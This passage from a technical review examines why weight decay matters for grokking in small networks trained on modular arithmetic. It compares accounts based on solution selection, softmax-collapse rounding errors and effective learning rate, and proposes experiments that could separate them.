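Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, limited the logits through the network's architecture. He rescaled the transformer's internal vectors to length 1 after every operation and computed each logit as 10 times a cosine, which kept every logit between −10 and 10. With 113 classes, the logit margin therefore cannot exceed 15.3, which is too low for softmax collapse in fp32.

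On addition modulo 113 with 30% of the pairs, this network generalized after an average of 2,480 epochs without weight decay and 2,400 with λ = 1. A standard transformer at the same learning rate took 54,160 epochs. All ten random starts succeeded in each case. Decay was no longer needed once the architecture limited the size of vectors and logits, and it slowed the network down at a higher learning rate.

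When the task was composing permutations of five objects, the same design fitted the training set, but none of its ten random starts generalized within 100,000 epochs, with or without weight decay, even though its logits were as bounded as before. The standard transformer grokked in eight out of ten. Yildirim concludes that restricting vectors to a sphere suits modular arithmetic, where the general rule places numbers on circles, but hinders tasks with a different structure.

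Bounding the logits was therefore not sufficient on this task, even though collapse was impossible. The restriction may also have made the general rule harder to represent, so the failure does not prove that bounded logits would be insufficient in an ordinary transformer. But the failure does mean that the speed-up on addition may come as much from the geometry as from the absence of large logits.

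### How far each step turns the weights

The other proposed benefit of weight decay is that it keeps step sizes in a useful range. A step of length s at right angles to a weight vector θ turns it by about s/‖θ‖ radians. AdamW's steps have a length roughly proportional to the learning rate η, so its effective learning rate is η/‖θ‖. In the networks for addition modulo 97 whose squared norm fell from about 3,900 to 300, the effective learning rate rose 3.6-fold while η stayed the same.

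The effect is clearest in networks with normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. If such a layer directly follows a weight matrix, doubling the matrix leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so for plain gradient descent the effective learning rate is η/‖θ‖². *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that the loss gradient is always at right angles to these weights, while decay pulls them straight towards zero, so decay directly changes only their length. Decay cannot favor a solution with a smaller norm, because the same solution exists at every norm, so any help it gives has to come through the step size.

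A short calculation gives the size of this effect. A step of length s at right angles to the weights adds s² to their squared norm. Without decay the norm keeps growing, and each step turns the weights less than the one before. Decay removes a fraction of about 2ηλ of the squared norm per step. The two balance when s² = 2ηλ‖θ‖², and each step then turns the weights by

s/‖θ‖ = √(2ηλ)

For η = 0.001 and λ = 1, this angle is 0.045 radians, or about 2.6 degrees. Language model developers now use such quantities to tune training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) replaces a joint search over learning rate and weight decay with separate searches over the effective learning rate and the norm at which the weights settle.

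Li compared ordinary decay with a version that subtracts the same amount from every singular value of a weight matrix, which favors low-rank matrices and, unlike ordinary decay, changes their direction. A transformer with normalized attention, trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps with this version but stayed below 50% with ordinary decay. Li takes this as a sign that ordinary decay has no useful effect once the gradients have vanished. But his experiments used decay strengths of 0.05 at most, far below the usual λ = 1, and 3,000 steps is a short run for grokking.

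### Triggering grokking with the learning rate

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, tested whether the effective learning rate controls grokking. They trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 117, for a million steps each, over a grid of learning rates and decay strengths. They let the weight norm change freely in one set of runs and periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm in the other. Almost every network memorized its training pairs within about 1,000 steps.

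Networks generalized reliably only with strong decay when their weight norm was free to change, though a higher learning rate could make up for weaker decay. With the norm fixed, they generalized quickly from every random start, and the strength of decay mattered much less. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the effective learning rate, not the norm on its own, is responsible for grokking.

The fixed-norm runs are good evidence that grokking does not require the norm to fall below its starting value. They are weaker evidence that the effective learning rate is the cause, because these transformers had no normalization layers, so fixing the norm also prevented overall weight growth from increasing the logits.

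A second experiment changed only the learning rate. Lyle and colleagues added normalization layers, kept the norm fixed, and trained at a learning rate too low for grokking. After a chosen number of steps, they raised the rate and then slowly lowered it. This triggered grokking even after several hundred thousand steps of memorization, provided the increase was large enough to change the network's internal features. They tracked these changes by counting how many neurons switched on or off for the training examples. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 changed the features and led to grokking, while raising it to 0.001 did neither.

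Since the data and the norm of the weight matrices did not change when the learning rate rose, this is strong evidence that a network can memorize for a long time simply because its steps are too small. Weight decay could end this period of memorization by shrinking the weights.

When Lyle and colleagues first added the normalization layers, the fixed-norm networks failed to generalize, even at high effective learning rates. They trace the failure to the attention mechanism, which uses a softmax to weight its inputs. Normalization made the logits entering this softmax so large that nearly all the weight went to a few inputs, which made training difficult. Applying weight decay only to the scale factors of the normalization layers fixed the problem, and the experiment with the raised learning rate depended on this fix. That experiment therefore still used weight decay to keep logits in range,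 though in the attention mechanism.

In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) found a similar problem in transformers trained on addition modulo 113. When they normalized only the inputs that determine the attention weights, the network did not generalize within 10,000 epochs. When they instead normalized the inputs to the perceptron layers, the network grokked faster than any other version. Those layers depended heavily on the size of their inputs during memorization, and this dependence weakened as the network grokked.

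Lyle and colleagues also warn that a network can make large changes to its features and still only move from one poor solution to another. The effective learning rate can explain why a network leaves a memorized solution, but something else must make it settle on the general rule rather than another poor solution.

### Separating step size from logit size

Researchers can change the step size by accident when testing something else. One common experiment multiplies all of a network's logits by a constant α. With squared loss and plain gradient descent, the gradient grows roughly as α², so researchers divide the learning rate by α² to keep the steps comparable. Singh, Misra and Orvieto point out that this correction is wrong for AdamW, where a factor of α in the gradient cancels. Dividing the learning rate by α² then shrinks the steps and weakens the decay as α grows.

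With the correction, a larger α slowed grokking, but with the learning rate held constant, it sped grokking up. The first result mostly reflects step size and decay, while in the second a larger α acts like a lower softmax temperature. Larger logits are therefore not always harmful, possibly because a large α lets the network produce the necessary logits from smaller weights.

Barron and colleagues describe networks with a normalization layer just before the output layer, where growth in the earlier weights shrinks the effective learning rate but leaves the logits unchanged. Each slingshot, a loss spike caused by rounding errors, enlarges those weights and so acts as an unintended cut in the learning rate. In networks without normalization, the weight norm, the logits and the effective learning rate all change together. Separating their effects requires experiments that hold the norm fixed,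 as in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, or change the softmax temperature, as in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*.

### Weight decay in language models

The clearest demonstration that weight decay can work through step size comes from language models. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on web text for 50,000 iterations. Decay of 0.1 or 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay. Preventing overfitting cannot explain this, because the model saw nearly all its text only once and, even without decay, did about as well on new text as on training text.

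D'Angelo and colleagues then trained the model without decay but adjusted the learning rate at every step so that η/‖θ‖ matched its value in a run with decay. In fp32, the loss curve matched that run's throughout. Matching η/‖θ‖² instead, which would be right for plain gradient descent, made training diverge early.

In bf16, even the correctly matched runs diverged partway through. In another test, with a longer context and a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without decay diverged in bf16, while training in fp32 stayed stable. Adding decay stabilized the bf16 runs. Lowering the learning rate did too, but it slowed training. So at low precision, decay had a benefit that the effective learning rate did not explain. D'Angelo and colleagues do not trace the divergence to softmax collapse, and it may have a different cause.

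The parallel with grokking is limited. A language model that sees its text once has little chance to memorize it, so its training loss is a good guide to its test loss. In a grokking experiment, two networks can have the same training loss while one gets every test pair right and the other almost none, so matching training loss curves would not show that they had found the same solution.

Image classification is closer, since the network sees each training image many times. D'Angelo and colleagues found that networks trained with larger learning rates had lower test error, even when they ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and therefore the same L2-penalized loss. This counts against the idea that weight decay only minimizes the penalized loss. Their explanation is that decay keeps the training loss from vanishing, which preserves the random noise from training on small batches,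 and that this noise steers the network towards solutions that generalize. That mechanism cannot explain the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, who used the whole training set at every step and so had no such noise.

### What training at a fixed norm still favors

⊥Grad counts against the claim that a network has to reach a smaller weight norm to generalize, though its lack of a norm penalty can make it look like evidence against the regularizer view more broadly. With plain gradient descent, each ⊥Grad step is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared norm grows by η²‖g⊥‖². If a network trained this way generalizes, its norm is therefore at least as large as when training began.

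The theory of circuit efficiency does much better on this test. In its toy model, the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm of the generalizing one to produce the same logits. We can fix the squared norm w_G² + 4w_M² at 80 instead of penalizing it, then find the lowest training loss, which occurs where the total logit is largest.

| Circuits in use | w_G | w_M | Total logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing only | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
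| Generalizing only | 8.9 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Best mixture | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The best mixture is 4:1, the same split that weight decay produces in this model. At a fixed norm, the training loss itself favors the more efficient circuit, because using it is the only way left to get larger logits.

The same holds beyond the toy model. ⊥Grad stops where the gradient is parallel to the weights. In a homogeneous network that has fitted its training data, this means ∇L = −μθ for some positive μ, unless the gradient is zero. This is also the condition for a stationary point of L + (μ/2)‖θ‖², the loss with an L2 penalty of strength μ. Training with that penalty could therefore also stop at any such point.

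Efficiency could even help explain why ⊥Grad removes the delay. If a memorizing circuit cannot fit the whole training set at the starting norm, the network has to learn the general rule before its training accuracy can reach 100%. Training and test accuracy rise together, which fits this explanation, but Prieto and colleagues did not measure how well their networks could memorize at that norm.

⊥Grad and weight decay can thus favor the same solutions but differ greatly in speed. With weight decay, the network can first lower its loss by increasing its weight norm, and decay then takes a time of order 1/(ηλ) to undo that increase. ⊥Grad mostly avoids this delay because the norm barely grows.

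## What each account predicts and which experiments separate them

In exact arithmetic, a network trained on cross-entropy tends towards a solution with a large margin relative to its weight norm, whether it has very little weight decay or none. We can therefore learn little about what weight decay did from finding such a solution at the end of training. The accounts differ more in their predictions about how long the network takes to reach that solution, whether rounding stops it first, and how it responds when researchers intervene during training.

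### Small norm and large margin

Suppose a homogeneous network of degree L classifies every training example correctly, and let q be its smallest margin on any of them. (For this comparison the margin is the gap between the correct logit and its largest rival, which scales exactly with the logits.) Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies q by c^L, so comparing two solutions requires a correction for the size of their weights. The normalized margin makes that correction:

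γ = q/‖θ‖^L

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) shows that the solution with the largest γ also has the smallest norm at a fixed margin. Multiplying the weights by q^(−1/L) brings the smallest margin to 1. The norm is then ‖θ‖/q^(1/L) = γ^(−1/L), which falls as γ rises.

Two solutions of a two-layer network can have the same smallest margin, 9, but different norms, 6 and 3. Their normalized margins γ, the smallest margin divided by the squared norm, are then 9/36 = 0.25 and 9/9 = 1. Dividing all the weights by 3 reduces both smallest margins to 1 and the norms to 2 and 1. Preferring a small norm at a fixed margin is therefore the same as preferring a large normalized margin. Circuit efficiency makes the same comparison between parts of a network, because it measures how large a logit a given norm produces.

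### Margin maximization with and without a penalty

Rosset and colleagues, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, showed that minimizing cross-entropy plus a penalty on a linear model's weights leads to the direction with the largest minimum margin as the penalty vanishes. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved the same for homogeneous networks of any depth and width, where the weights that minimize the total loss with a vanishing L2 penalty have the largest normalized margin the architecture allows.

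Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent without a weight penalty still turns a linear model towards the largest margin, provided that some linear model can fit all the data. Each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−margin). If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first contributes about 7.4 times as much as the second. Doubling the weights makes the margins 20 and 24, and the ratio rises to about 55. Eventually, only the examples with the smallest margins determine the direction of the weights, and further training raises those margins.

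The weights grow as log t, and the shortfall from the largest margin shrinks as 1/log t, so training for a million units of time instead of a thousand only halves the shortfall. Lyu and Li extended the analysis to homogeneous networks and showed that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, while the norm grows as (log t)^(1/L). When they trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a fixed learning rate, the normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012.

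This implicit bias of gradient descent is the second force that Varma and colleagues suggested might explain grokking without weight decay. In the account by Prieto and colleagues, softmax collapse interrupts this same process. Both groups can therefore agree on the solution training should reach and still disagree about what weight decay contributes.

### Where the two routes can part

The match depends on the loss falling exponentially with the margin, and on the network being homogeneous and already fitting its training data. Lyu and Li cover ReLU networks only in the limit of infinitely small steps, and their result for ordinary gradient descent requires smooth networks. Changing the optimizer can also change which solution training approaches, as Soudry and colleagues point out for Adam.

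In deep networks, local and global optima can also differ. Wei and colleagues describe the global minimum of the penalized loss, which training may never reach. Lyu and Li prove only that training approaches a direction satisfying the first-order conditions for the largest normalized margin. Those conditions guarantee the largest margin in a linear model, but in a deep network a memorizing solution could satisfy them even when a general rule has a much larger normalized margin. Runs with and without decay could therefore end at different solutions without contradicting the theorems.

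The decay strengths used in practice are also not vanishingly small, and Soudry and colleagues note that a fixed positive penalty generally does not lead to the largest margin. In the earlier comparison of two solutions for 100 examples, A has a larger minimum margin than B, but its exponential loss is lower only after the margins have grown by a factor of 2.3. Decay strong enough to prevent that much growth would favor B.

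Rosset and colleagues leave open whether the solution with the largest margin generalizes. Wei and colleagues constructed a case where it does, in which two of the d input coordinates determine the label and the others are random noise. A two-layer network that minimizes the weakly penalized loss generalizes from a number of examples proportional to d, while a classifier restricted to the network's random starting features needs a number proportional to d². In the theory of Lyu and colleagues, a network early in training resembles such a classifier, so the example shows how an early fit can fail on data from which a later one generalizes.

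### A network with one weight

The amount of decay needed to prevent rounding errors can differ enormously from the amount needed to change the solution quickly. The earlier model with a single weight w, which is also its margin, makes this easy to calculate. With a simpler exponential loss and an L2 penalty, the total is

e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²

and under gradient flow the weight changes at the rate

dw/dt = e^(−w) − λw

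Without decay, the weight grows from w = 0 as w = log(1 + t). The margin reaches the fp32 precision threshold of 16.6 at about t = 1.7 × 10⁷ and the fp64 threshold at about t = 9 × 10¹⁵. With decay, the weight stops growing where e^(−w) = λw.

| λ | Margin at rest | Loss gradient at rest | Timescale of decay, 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 3.4 | 0.034 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 | 0.00072 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 11.4 | 0.000011 | 1,000,000 |
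| 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 16.6 | 0.00000006 | 280,000,000 |

Any λ above about 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ keeps the margin below the fp32 threshold. If decay only had to prevent softmax collapse, the top three rows would work equally well. But a network drifting along a set of perfect fits takes time of order 1/λ, which is 10,000 times longer in the third row than in the first. The gradient at rest varies by a factor of about 3,000 between the same two rows, so an account based on shrinking gradients also predicts that λ matters.

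AdamW's steps barely shrink until the gradient nears ε, so at a learning rate of 0.001 the weight without decay reaches the threshold of 16.6 after about 17,000 steps, compared with 17 billion for plain gradient descent. Keeping the weight below the threshold takes a λ of about 0.05 with AdamW and ε = 10⁻⁸, more than ten million times the λ that is enough for gradient descent. In the transformers that Barron and colleagues trained with AdamW, the margin could pass 16.6 even at λ = 1. So the rounding account can also explain why ordinary changes in λ matter in the usual grokking experiments.

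Two further rounding effects complicate a test with plain gradient descent. First, if the weight is stored in fp32 and the learning rate is 0.001, the weight stops growing at 8 because further steps are too small to change it. A test therefore needs enough precision in the weights as well as in the softmax. Second, weights can grow much faster than logarithmically after a collapse. Liu, Cao and colleagues trained an image classifier without weight decay until about half of its training examples had collapsed. Removing the drift caused by the missing gradients substantially slowed the late growth of its weights.

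### The estimate of 10¹⁰⁰ steps

Lyu and colleagues removed weight decay from their two-layer ReLU network for addition modulo 97 to see how long margin maximization alone would take to produce grokking. They trained it on 40% of the pairs with cross-entropy, using steps small enough to stay close to gradient flow. They divided the learning rate by the current loss at every step because training would otherwise have become extremely slow. They added up the learning rates to find how much gradient-flow time the run represented.

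With weight decay of λ = 0.0001, this kind of network had generalized after about ten million steps at a learning rate of 0.002, or 20,000 units of time. Without decay, test accuracy was still near zero at a time of about 10¹⁰⁰. It then rose slowly and reached 100% at around 10 to the power 10,000.

Liu, Cao and colleagues cite the result as an estimate that grokking without decay would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps of gradient descent. The figure is actually a sum of learning rates, and it marks when the improvement starts rather than when it ends. At a fixed learning rate of 0.002, the number of steps would be 500 times that sum.

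The one-weight model shows why such an experiment is feasible. Dividing the learning rate by the loss, e^(−w), cancels the shrinking gradient, so every step adds η to the weight. Reaching a margin of about 230 then takes 23,000 steps if η is 0.01, compared with a time of 10¹⁰⁰ at a fixed learning rate. The long wait comes from keeping the learning rate fixed while the gradient vanishes, so it doesn't predict how long AdamW would take, because AdamW compensates for small gradients until they approach ε.

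A margin of 230 is far above even the fp64 threshold of 36.7, so in this network an ordinary softmax in any common format would have collapsed long before margin maximization improved test accuracy. That supports the argument that rounding cuts the process short. Even with exact arithmetic, though, plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate would take impractically long to reach that improvement.

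The claim by Prieto and colleagues that gradient descent leads to grokking by default could therefore be true in the limit but irrelevant to any real run. For the claim to apply to real runs, there must be a mechanism that works much faster than the one Lyu and colleagues measured. Networks trained with StableMax did grok without weight decay in ordinary runs, but those runs used a different loss and AdamW.

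### Predictions for eight tests

The table treats each proposed role of weight decay separately. "Selection" means that decay favors a solution that needs a smaller weight norm. "Rounding" means that decay only prevents softmax collapse. "Range" means that decay keeps logits and step sizes useful even in exact arithmetic. The predictions are for training runs of ordinary length with cross-entropy loss. Where the last column names two accounts, the test cannot distinguish between them.

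| Test | Selection | Rounding | Range | Accounts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate arithmetic without decay | No grokking, or very late | Grokking | No grokking, or very late | Selection and range |
| Accurate arithmetic with decay | Decay still helps | Decay adds nothing | Decay still helps | Selection and range |
| Norm held fixed at various values | Generalization is easier at smaller norms | Learning fails above a norm that depends on the number format | Larger norms mean a longer delay | Selection and range |
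| Temperature changed at a fixed norm, with margins below the threshold | Same delay | Same delay | Different delay | Selection and rounding |
| λ varied under gradient descent | Delay proportional to 1/λ | Same delay for any λ above a trace | Shorter delay at larger λ, up to a point | Selection and range |
| Decay switched on after memorization | Grokking | Grokking | Grokking | All three |
| Decay switched off during the delay | Progress nearly stops | Progress continues until collapse | Progress continues but slows as logits grow | Rounding and range |
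| Generalizing network retrained on too little data | Network loses the rule | Network keeps the rule | Network keeps the rule | Rounding and range |

The most direct way to test the rounding account is to change the precision while keeping the loss function the same. StableMax changes the loss function. A softmax in fp64 keeps it, but computes it accurately only up to a margin of 36.7. The corrected cross-entropy of Barron and colleagues is better suited to the test because it computes the original loss accurately at larger margins too.

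A negative result would still need careful interpretation, because Prieto and colleagues combine the rounding and range accounts. They say naive loss minimization causes the delay and softmax collapse causes the complete failure to grok. If a network with accurate arithmetic and no decay groks late, that contradicts the strict rounding account but fits their combined one. If it never groks, they could reply that the run was too short, and with plain gradient descent the figure of 10¹⁰⁰ shows how long a run might need to be.

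The selection and range accounts are the hardest to tell apart. Both predict that decay helps when arithmetic is accurate, and both can predict the same timing. Decay takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to shrink the weights, whether the benefit comes from a more efficient solution or from smaller logits and larger changes in weight direction per step. Even a precise fit to a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) therefore can't distinguish the two accounts.

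Holding the norm fixed rules out the simplest version of selection, in which the norm has to fall before the network generalizes. It does not rule out circuit efficiency, because at a fixed norm the circuit that produces larger logits still has a lower training loss. Rounding errors can also make the results of such runs misleading. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, a network held at a very large norm grokked in fp32 while many of its examples were in softmax collapse. The same network did not grok in float64, so the rounding errors seem to have helped.

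Changing the temperature while holding the norm fixed gets closer to separating selection from range. Dividing all the logits by the same number scales the logit-to-norm ratios of the memorizing and generalizing circuits equally, so their relative efficiency does not change. If the delay before generalization changes anyway, the size of the logits matters in its own right. The norm has to stay fixed during the test, or the network can undo the temperature change by growing its weights. However, selection at a fixed norm works through the loss, and the temperature affects how much the loss falls as the logits grow. A change in the delay would therefore be clearer evidence against an explanation based on norm alone than against one based on efficiency.

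Switching weight decay on after memorization is a poor test, because all three accounts predict that the network will start to generalize. It is more useful to switch decay off once it has brought the logits and step sizes into range, but while test accuracy is still low. If decay only had to create good conditions for learning, the network should keep improving for a while without it. If decay was moving the weights towards a more efficient solution, most of the progress should stop. Some could continue even then, because gradient descent on cross-entropy also raises the normalized margin, though perhaps too slowly to notice.

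This experiment can separate the accounts only if researchers remove weight decay at the right time. If they remove it immediately after memorization, the weights may still be so large that the selection and range accounts both predict failure. If they wait until the general rule has taken over the logits, all three accounts predict success. They need to remove it between these points, and to track the logits and the effective learning rate to confirm that both were already in range.

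Ungrokking experiments retrain a generalizing network on too little data, which tests selection without relying on the length of a delay. They need a control at λ = 0 because, on a small enough training set, memorizing has the larger normalized margin, so the implicit bias of gradient descent also favors it. A network without weight decay might therefore also lose the rule, but much later. If it lost the rule just as quickly, weight decay could not be the main reason the network stopped generalizing.

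A network may need weight decay for more than one reason, and a single comparison would then be misleading. It is more informative to train with and without decay in both ordinary and accurate arithmetic, for four runs in total. If decay shortens the delay only in ordinary arithmetic, its benefit comes from preventing rounding errors. An equal benefit in both would point to selection or range. If decay helps in accurate arithmetic but helps more in ordinary arithmetic, it helps in at least two ways.

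## Removing rounding errors with weight decay on and off

Barron and colleagues provide the best evidence comparing ordinary and accurate arithmetic with and without weight decay, although they used one task with decay and another without. They trained networks in fp32 with standard cross-entropy and with a corrected version that computes the same loss but avoids softmax collapse. The table gives their test accuracies.

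| | Standard cross-entropy | Corrected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Decay on: a + b mod 31, λ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 94.3% | 100% |
| Decay off: a² + b² mod 97, λ = 0, ε = 10⁻¹⁶ | rises to 61%, then falls to 23% | 85% |

Only the calculation of the loss differs within each row, so comparing results across a row is a fair test of rounding. Down each column, the task, the network and AdamW's constant ε change along with λ, so differences there can't be attributed to weight decay alone.

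### The same loss without the rounding

For an example with correct class t, the cross-entropy is log(1 + S), where S is the sum of e^(z_j − z_t) over the wrong classes j. Standard code adds S to 1 and takes the logarithm of the rounded result. The corrected code instead passes S to log1p, a library function that calculates log(1 + S) accurately even when S is tiny.

The correct logit z_t appears in this formula only through the differences z_j − z_t. Raising it slightly has the same effect as lowering all the wrong logits by the same amount, so its gradient is minus the sum of theirs. Automatic differentiation now computes this correctly. The correct class's gradient stays nonzero up to a margin m of about 88, where e^(−m) becomes too small for fp32.

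Unlike StableMax, the correction leaves the mathematical loss unchanged, so it cannot favor a different solution. If a network does better with the correction, rounding errors in the loss must have been hurting its performance. The correction does not remove rounding errors from other calculations, such as the weight updates.

### Rounding errors with weight decay on

For the test with weight decay, Barron and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and no normalization layers. They trained it on half of the 961 pairs for addition modulo 31, using full-batch AdamW with λ = 1 for 10,000 epochs, and varied the number format for calculating the loss. The accuracies are averages over three to five random starts, with standard deviations.

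| Format of the loss | Precision threshold | Standard: test accuracy | Standard: final margin | Corrected: test accuracy | Corrected: final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 5.5 | 93.3 ± 7.4% | 5.1 | 100.0 ± 0.1% | 17.9 |
| fp32 | 16.6 | 94.3 ± 5.4% | 13.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 17.9 |
| fp64 | 36.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 17.9 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 17.9 |

In fp64, the margin stays far below the threshold, and the standard and corrected losses give the same result. In the coarser formats, the standard loss does worse. In fp32, the model also groks faster with the corrected loss in all five random starts. Rounding errors therefore slow grokking and leave it less complete, even with strong weight decay.

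Still, random guessing would get only 3% of the answers right, so networks with weight decay learned most of the general rule despite the errors. They did so even in bf16, where collapse begins at a margin of only 5.5.

These results contradict the simplest version of the rounding account, in which weight decay works by keeping margins below the precision threshold. Liu, Cao and colleagues argue along these lines that margins should rarely reach the fp32 threshold because AdamW keeps each weight below about 1/λ in size. But at λ = 1, this bound lets every weight grow to about 1. A network can produce a large margin from many weights much smaller than that, as the transformers trained on addition modulo 31 did.

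### Why the margin stops near log(1/ε)

The margin levels off where AdamW's gradient term balances its decay term. For a weight θ with a steady gradient g, this happens when

|g|/(|g| + ε) = λ|θ|

The learning rate multiplies both terms, so it drops out. Solving for the gradient gives

|g| = ελ|θ|/(1 − λ|θ|)

At large margins, the gradient shrinks as Ce^(−m), where C depends on the network. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives the margin at which growth stops:

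m = log(1/ε) + log(C(1 − λ|θ|)/(λ|θ|))

Barron and colleagues keep only the first term, which is 18.4 at the default ε of 10⁻⁸. Omitting the second term makes their estimate approximate, but that term does not contain ε. So if C and the weights stay about the same, making ε 10,000 times smaller should raise the margin by log 10,000, or 9.2. When Barron and colleagues lowered ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² and then to 10⁻¹⁶, the margin rose by 9.5 and then by 9.4.

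The final margin depends only weakly on the decay strength λ, because λ enters through a logarithm. For small weights of a given size, halving λ raises the margin by only about 0.7. Lowering the final margin from 17.9 to the fp32 threshold of 16.6 would require decay three or four times as strong. Raising ε tenfold to 10⁻⁷ has a similar effect, since log(1/ε) is then 16.1. Barron and colleagues report that the standard loss settles without spikes at this ε.

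Weight decay limits the margin here only in combination with ε. With ε = 0 and λ = 1, in a test using a related optimizer called LaProp, the margin kept growing to about 81, where the gradients became too small for fp32. At the other settings, collapse depends on how the margin limit compares with the number format's threshold. At ε = 10⁻¹⁶, the limit is 36.8, just above the fp64 threshold of 36.7, and the standard loss reached only 97.2% test accuracy even in fp64.

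These results don't rule out a weaker version of the rounding account, in which decay could help by reversing collapse after it happens. When nearly all examples are above the threshold, the gradients almost vanish, but decay keeps shrinking the weights. This can bring some examples back below the threshold, where their gradients return. In Prieto and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, decay lowered the share of collapsed examples, which fits this version.

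Delayed generalization can also occur far from any collapse. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained one-hidden-layer networks on addition modulo 31 with weight decay and an optimizer whose gradient steps have a fixed length, however small the gradient. In all 20 runs, test accuracy rose from zero to at least 90% between updates 4,500 and 12,000. Throughout this period, training accuracy stayed at 100% and training loss varied by less than 8%.

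They also proved that, from specially constructed starting weights, a network can go from zero to 100% test accuracy while its cross-entropy stays within 0.0201 of the loss from random guessing. At that loss, with 101 possible answers, the logit margin is about −4.6, and the correct answer has the largest logit but only about 1% of the probability. Neither rounding nor a vanishing gradient can cause a delay under these conditions. However, all 20 runs used decay, so they do not show how much of the improvement depended on it.

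### Rounding errors with weight decay off

Barron and colleagues trained two-layer perceptrons without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97 in fp32. Test accuracy rose along the same path to 61% with the standard and corrected losses. Around step 1,250, the margin under the standard loss reached 16.6, the training loss spiked, and test accuracy fell to 23%. With the corrected loss, test accuracy kept rising to 85%. On a second task, a³ + b modulo 97, test accuracy with the standard loss fell similarly, from 60% to 21%.

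This is the clearest evidence so far that rounding errors can stop a network without weight decay from generalizing. Prieto and colleagues had already seen learning stop at the threshold, but their most successful remedy, StableMax, also changed the loss. Here both runs use the same loss, and they begin to differ only when rounding starts to matter.

In this run, the network trained on cross-entropy without weight decay and learned to answer most unseen pairs correctly within little more than a thousand steps, before the margin reached the threshold. On this task, then, it needed neither a weight penalty nor a very long run to start generalizing.

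It is less clear whether decay still helps once the rounding errors are gone. In another experiment, the same kind of perceptron reached 100% on both tasks with the corrected loss and λ = 0.2. This is higher than the 85% at λ = 0, which suggests that decay does more than prevent collapse. But ε was 10⁻¹² in the runs with decay and 10⁻¹⁶ in the runs without it, so the gap may not come from λ alone. The network without decay might also have reached 100% with more training. Settling this would take long runs with the corrected loss at several values of λ and a single value of ε.

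Without weight decay, AdamW's ε determines how quickly margins grow. In the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.001, AdamW takes about 37,000 steps to raise the margin to the fp64 threshold of 36.7 if ε is 10⁻¹⁶. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, it takes about 87 billion steps, because the updates shrink along with the gradient once the gradient falls below ε. The tiny ε in the experiment without decay therefore kept the updates large for longer than the default would have. At the default setting, the corrected run might have slowed down before reaching 85% because of shrinking updates rather than rounding errors.

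An especially useful experiment would be to train Prieto and colleagues' perceptron with the corrected cross-entropy on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. Without weight decay, that network stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax, even in float64, but grokked with StableMax. If it also grokked with the corrected cross-entropy, rounding must have been the obstacle. If it didn't, StableMax probably succeeded because of its different gradients.

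### How a rounding error becomes a loss spike

The fall from 61% to 23% was a slingshot, one of the loss spikes that occur when gradients lost in a softmax collapse suddenly return. A worked example by Liu, Cao and colleagues shows why this is so disruptive. Suppose the average gradient has been 3 × 10⁻⁹, and a gradient of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ suddenly appears. Adam gives the new value a weight of 10% in its running average of gradients and, at the setting used here, 5% in its running average of squared gradients. So a becomes 1.46 × 10⁻⁸, and √v becomes 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. With a learning rate of 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the update is

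0.001 × 1.46/(2.7 + 1) ≈ 0.0004

In a real network, the updates to the last layer averaged about 0.00001 before a spike and clustered around ±0.0004 during it. A single change of 0.0004 is harmless, but so many weights change by this much at once that the network's predictions become almost random.

Liu, Cao and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. First, they subtracted the average logit gradient from every logit's gradient, so the gradients again summed to zero. The spikes disappeared, which supports the claim that the imbalance causes them. Second, they switched from Adam to plain gradient descent once the loss was exactly zero, with a learning rate of 100,000 to imitate Adam's amplification of tiny gradients. A spike occurred at about the same time as with Adam, but the network never recovered. Adam's enlarged steps are therefore enough to set off a spike, while its ability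 to readjust lets training continue afterwards.

### When spikes help and when they harm

Spikes had opposite effects in two experiments without weight decay. Liu, Cao and colleagues trained a transformer on division modulo 97, and spikes raised its test accuracy in stages. In Barron and colleagues' perceptrons, however, a single spike wiped out most of the progress.

The effect of a spike probably depends on the state of the network when it occurs. After most examples have collapsed, a network learns little, and a spike can restart learning by bringing gradients back. Liu, Cao and colleagues add that the spike may move the network towards solutions that generalize better, but they offer this only as an interpretation. To show that the spikes caused the improvement, the same network would have to do worse in an equally long run with the loss in float64. The perceptrons, by contrast, were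 still improving quickly when the spike hit, so it could set them back much more.

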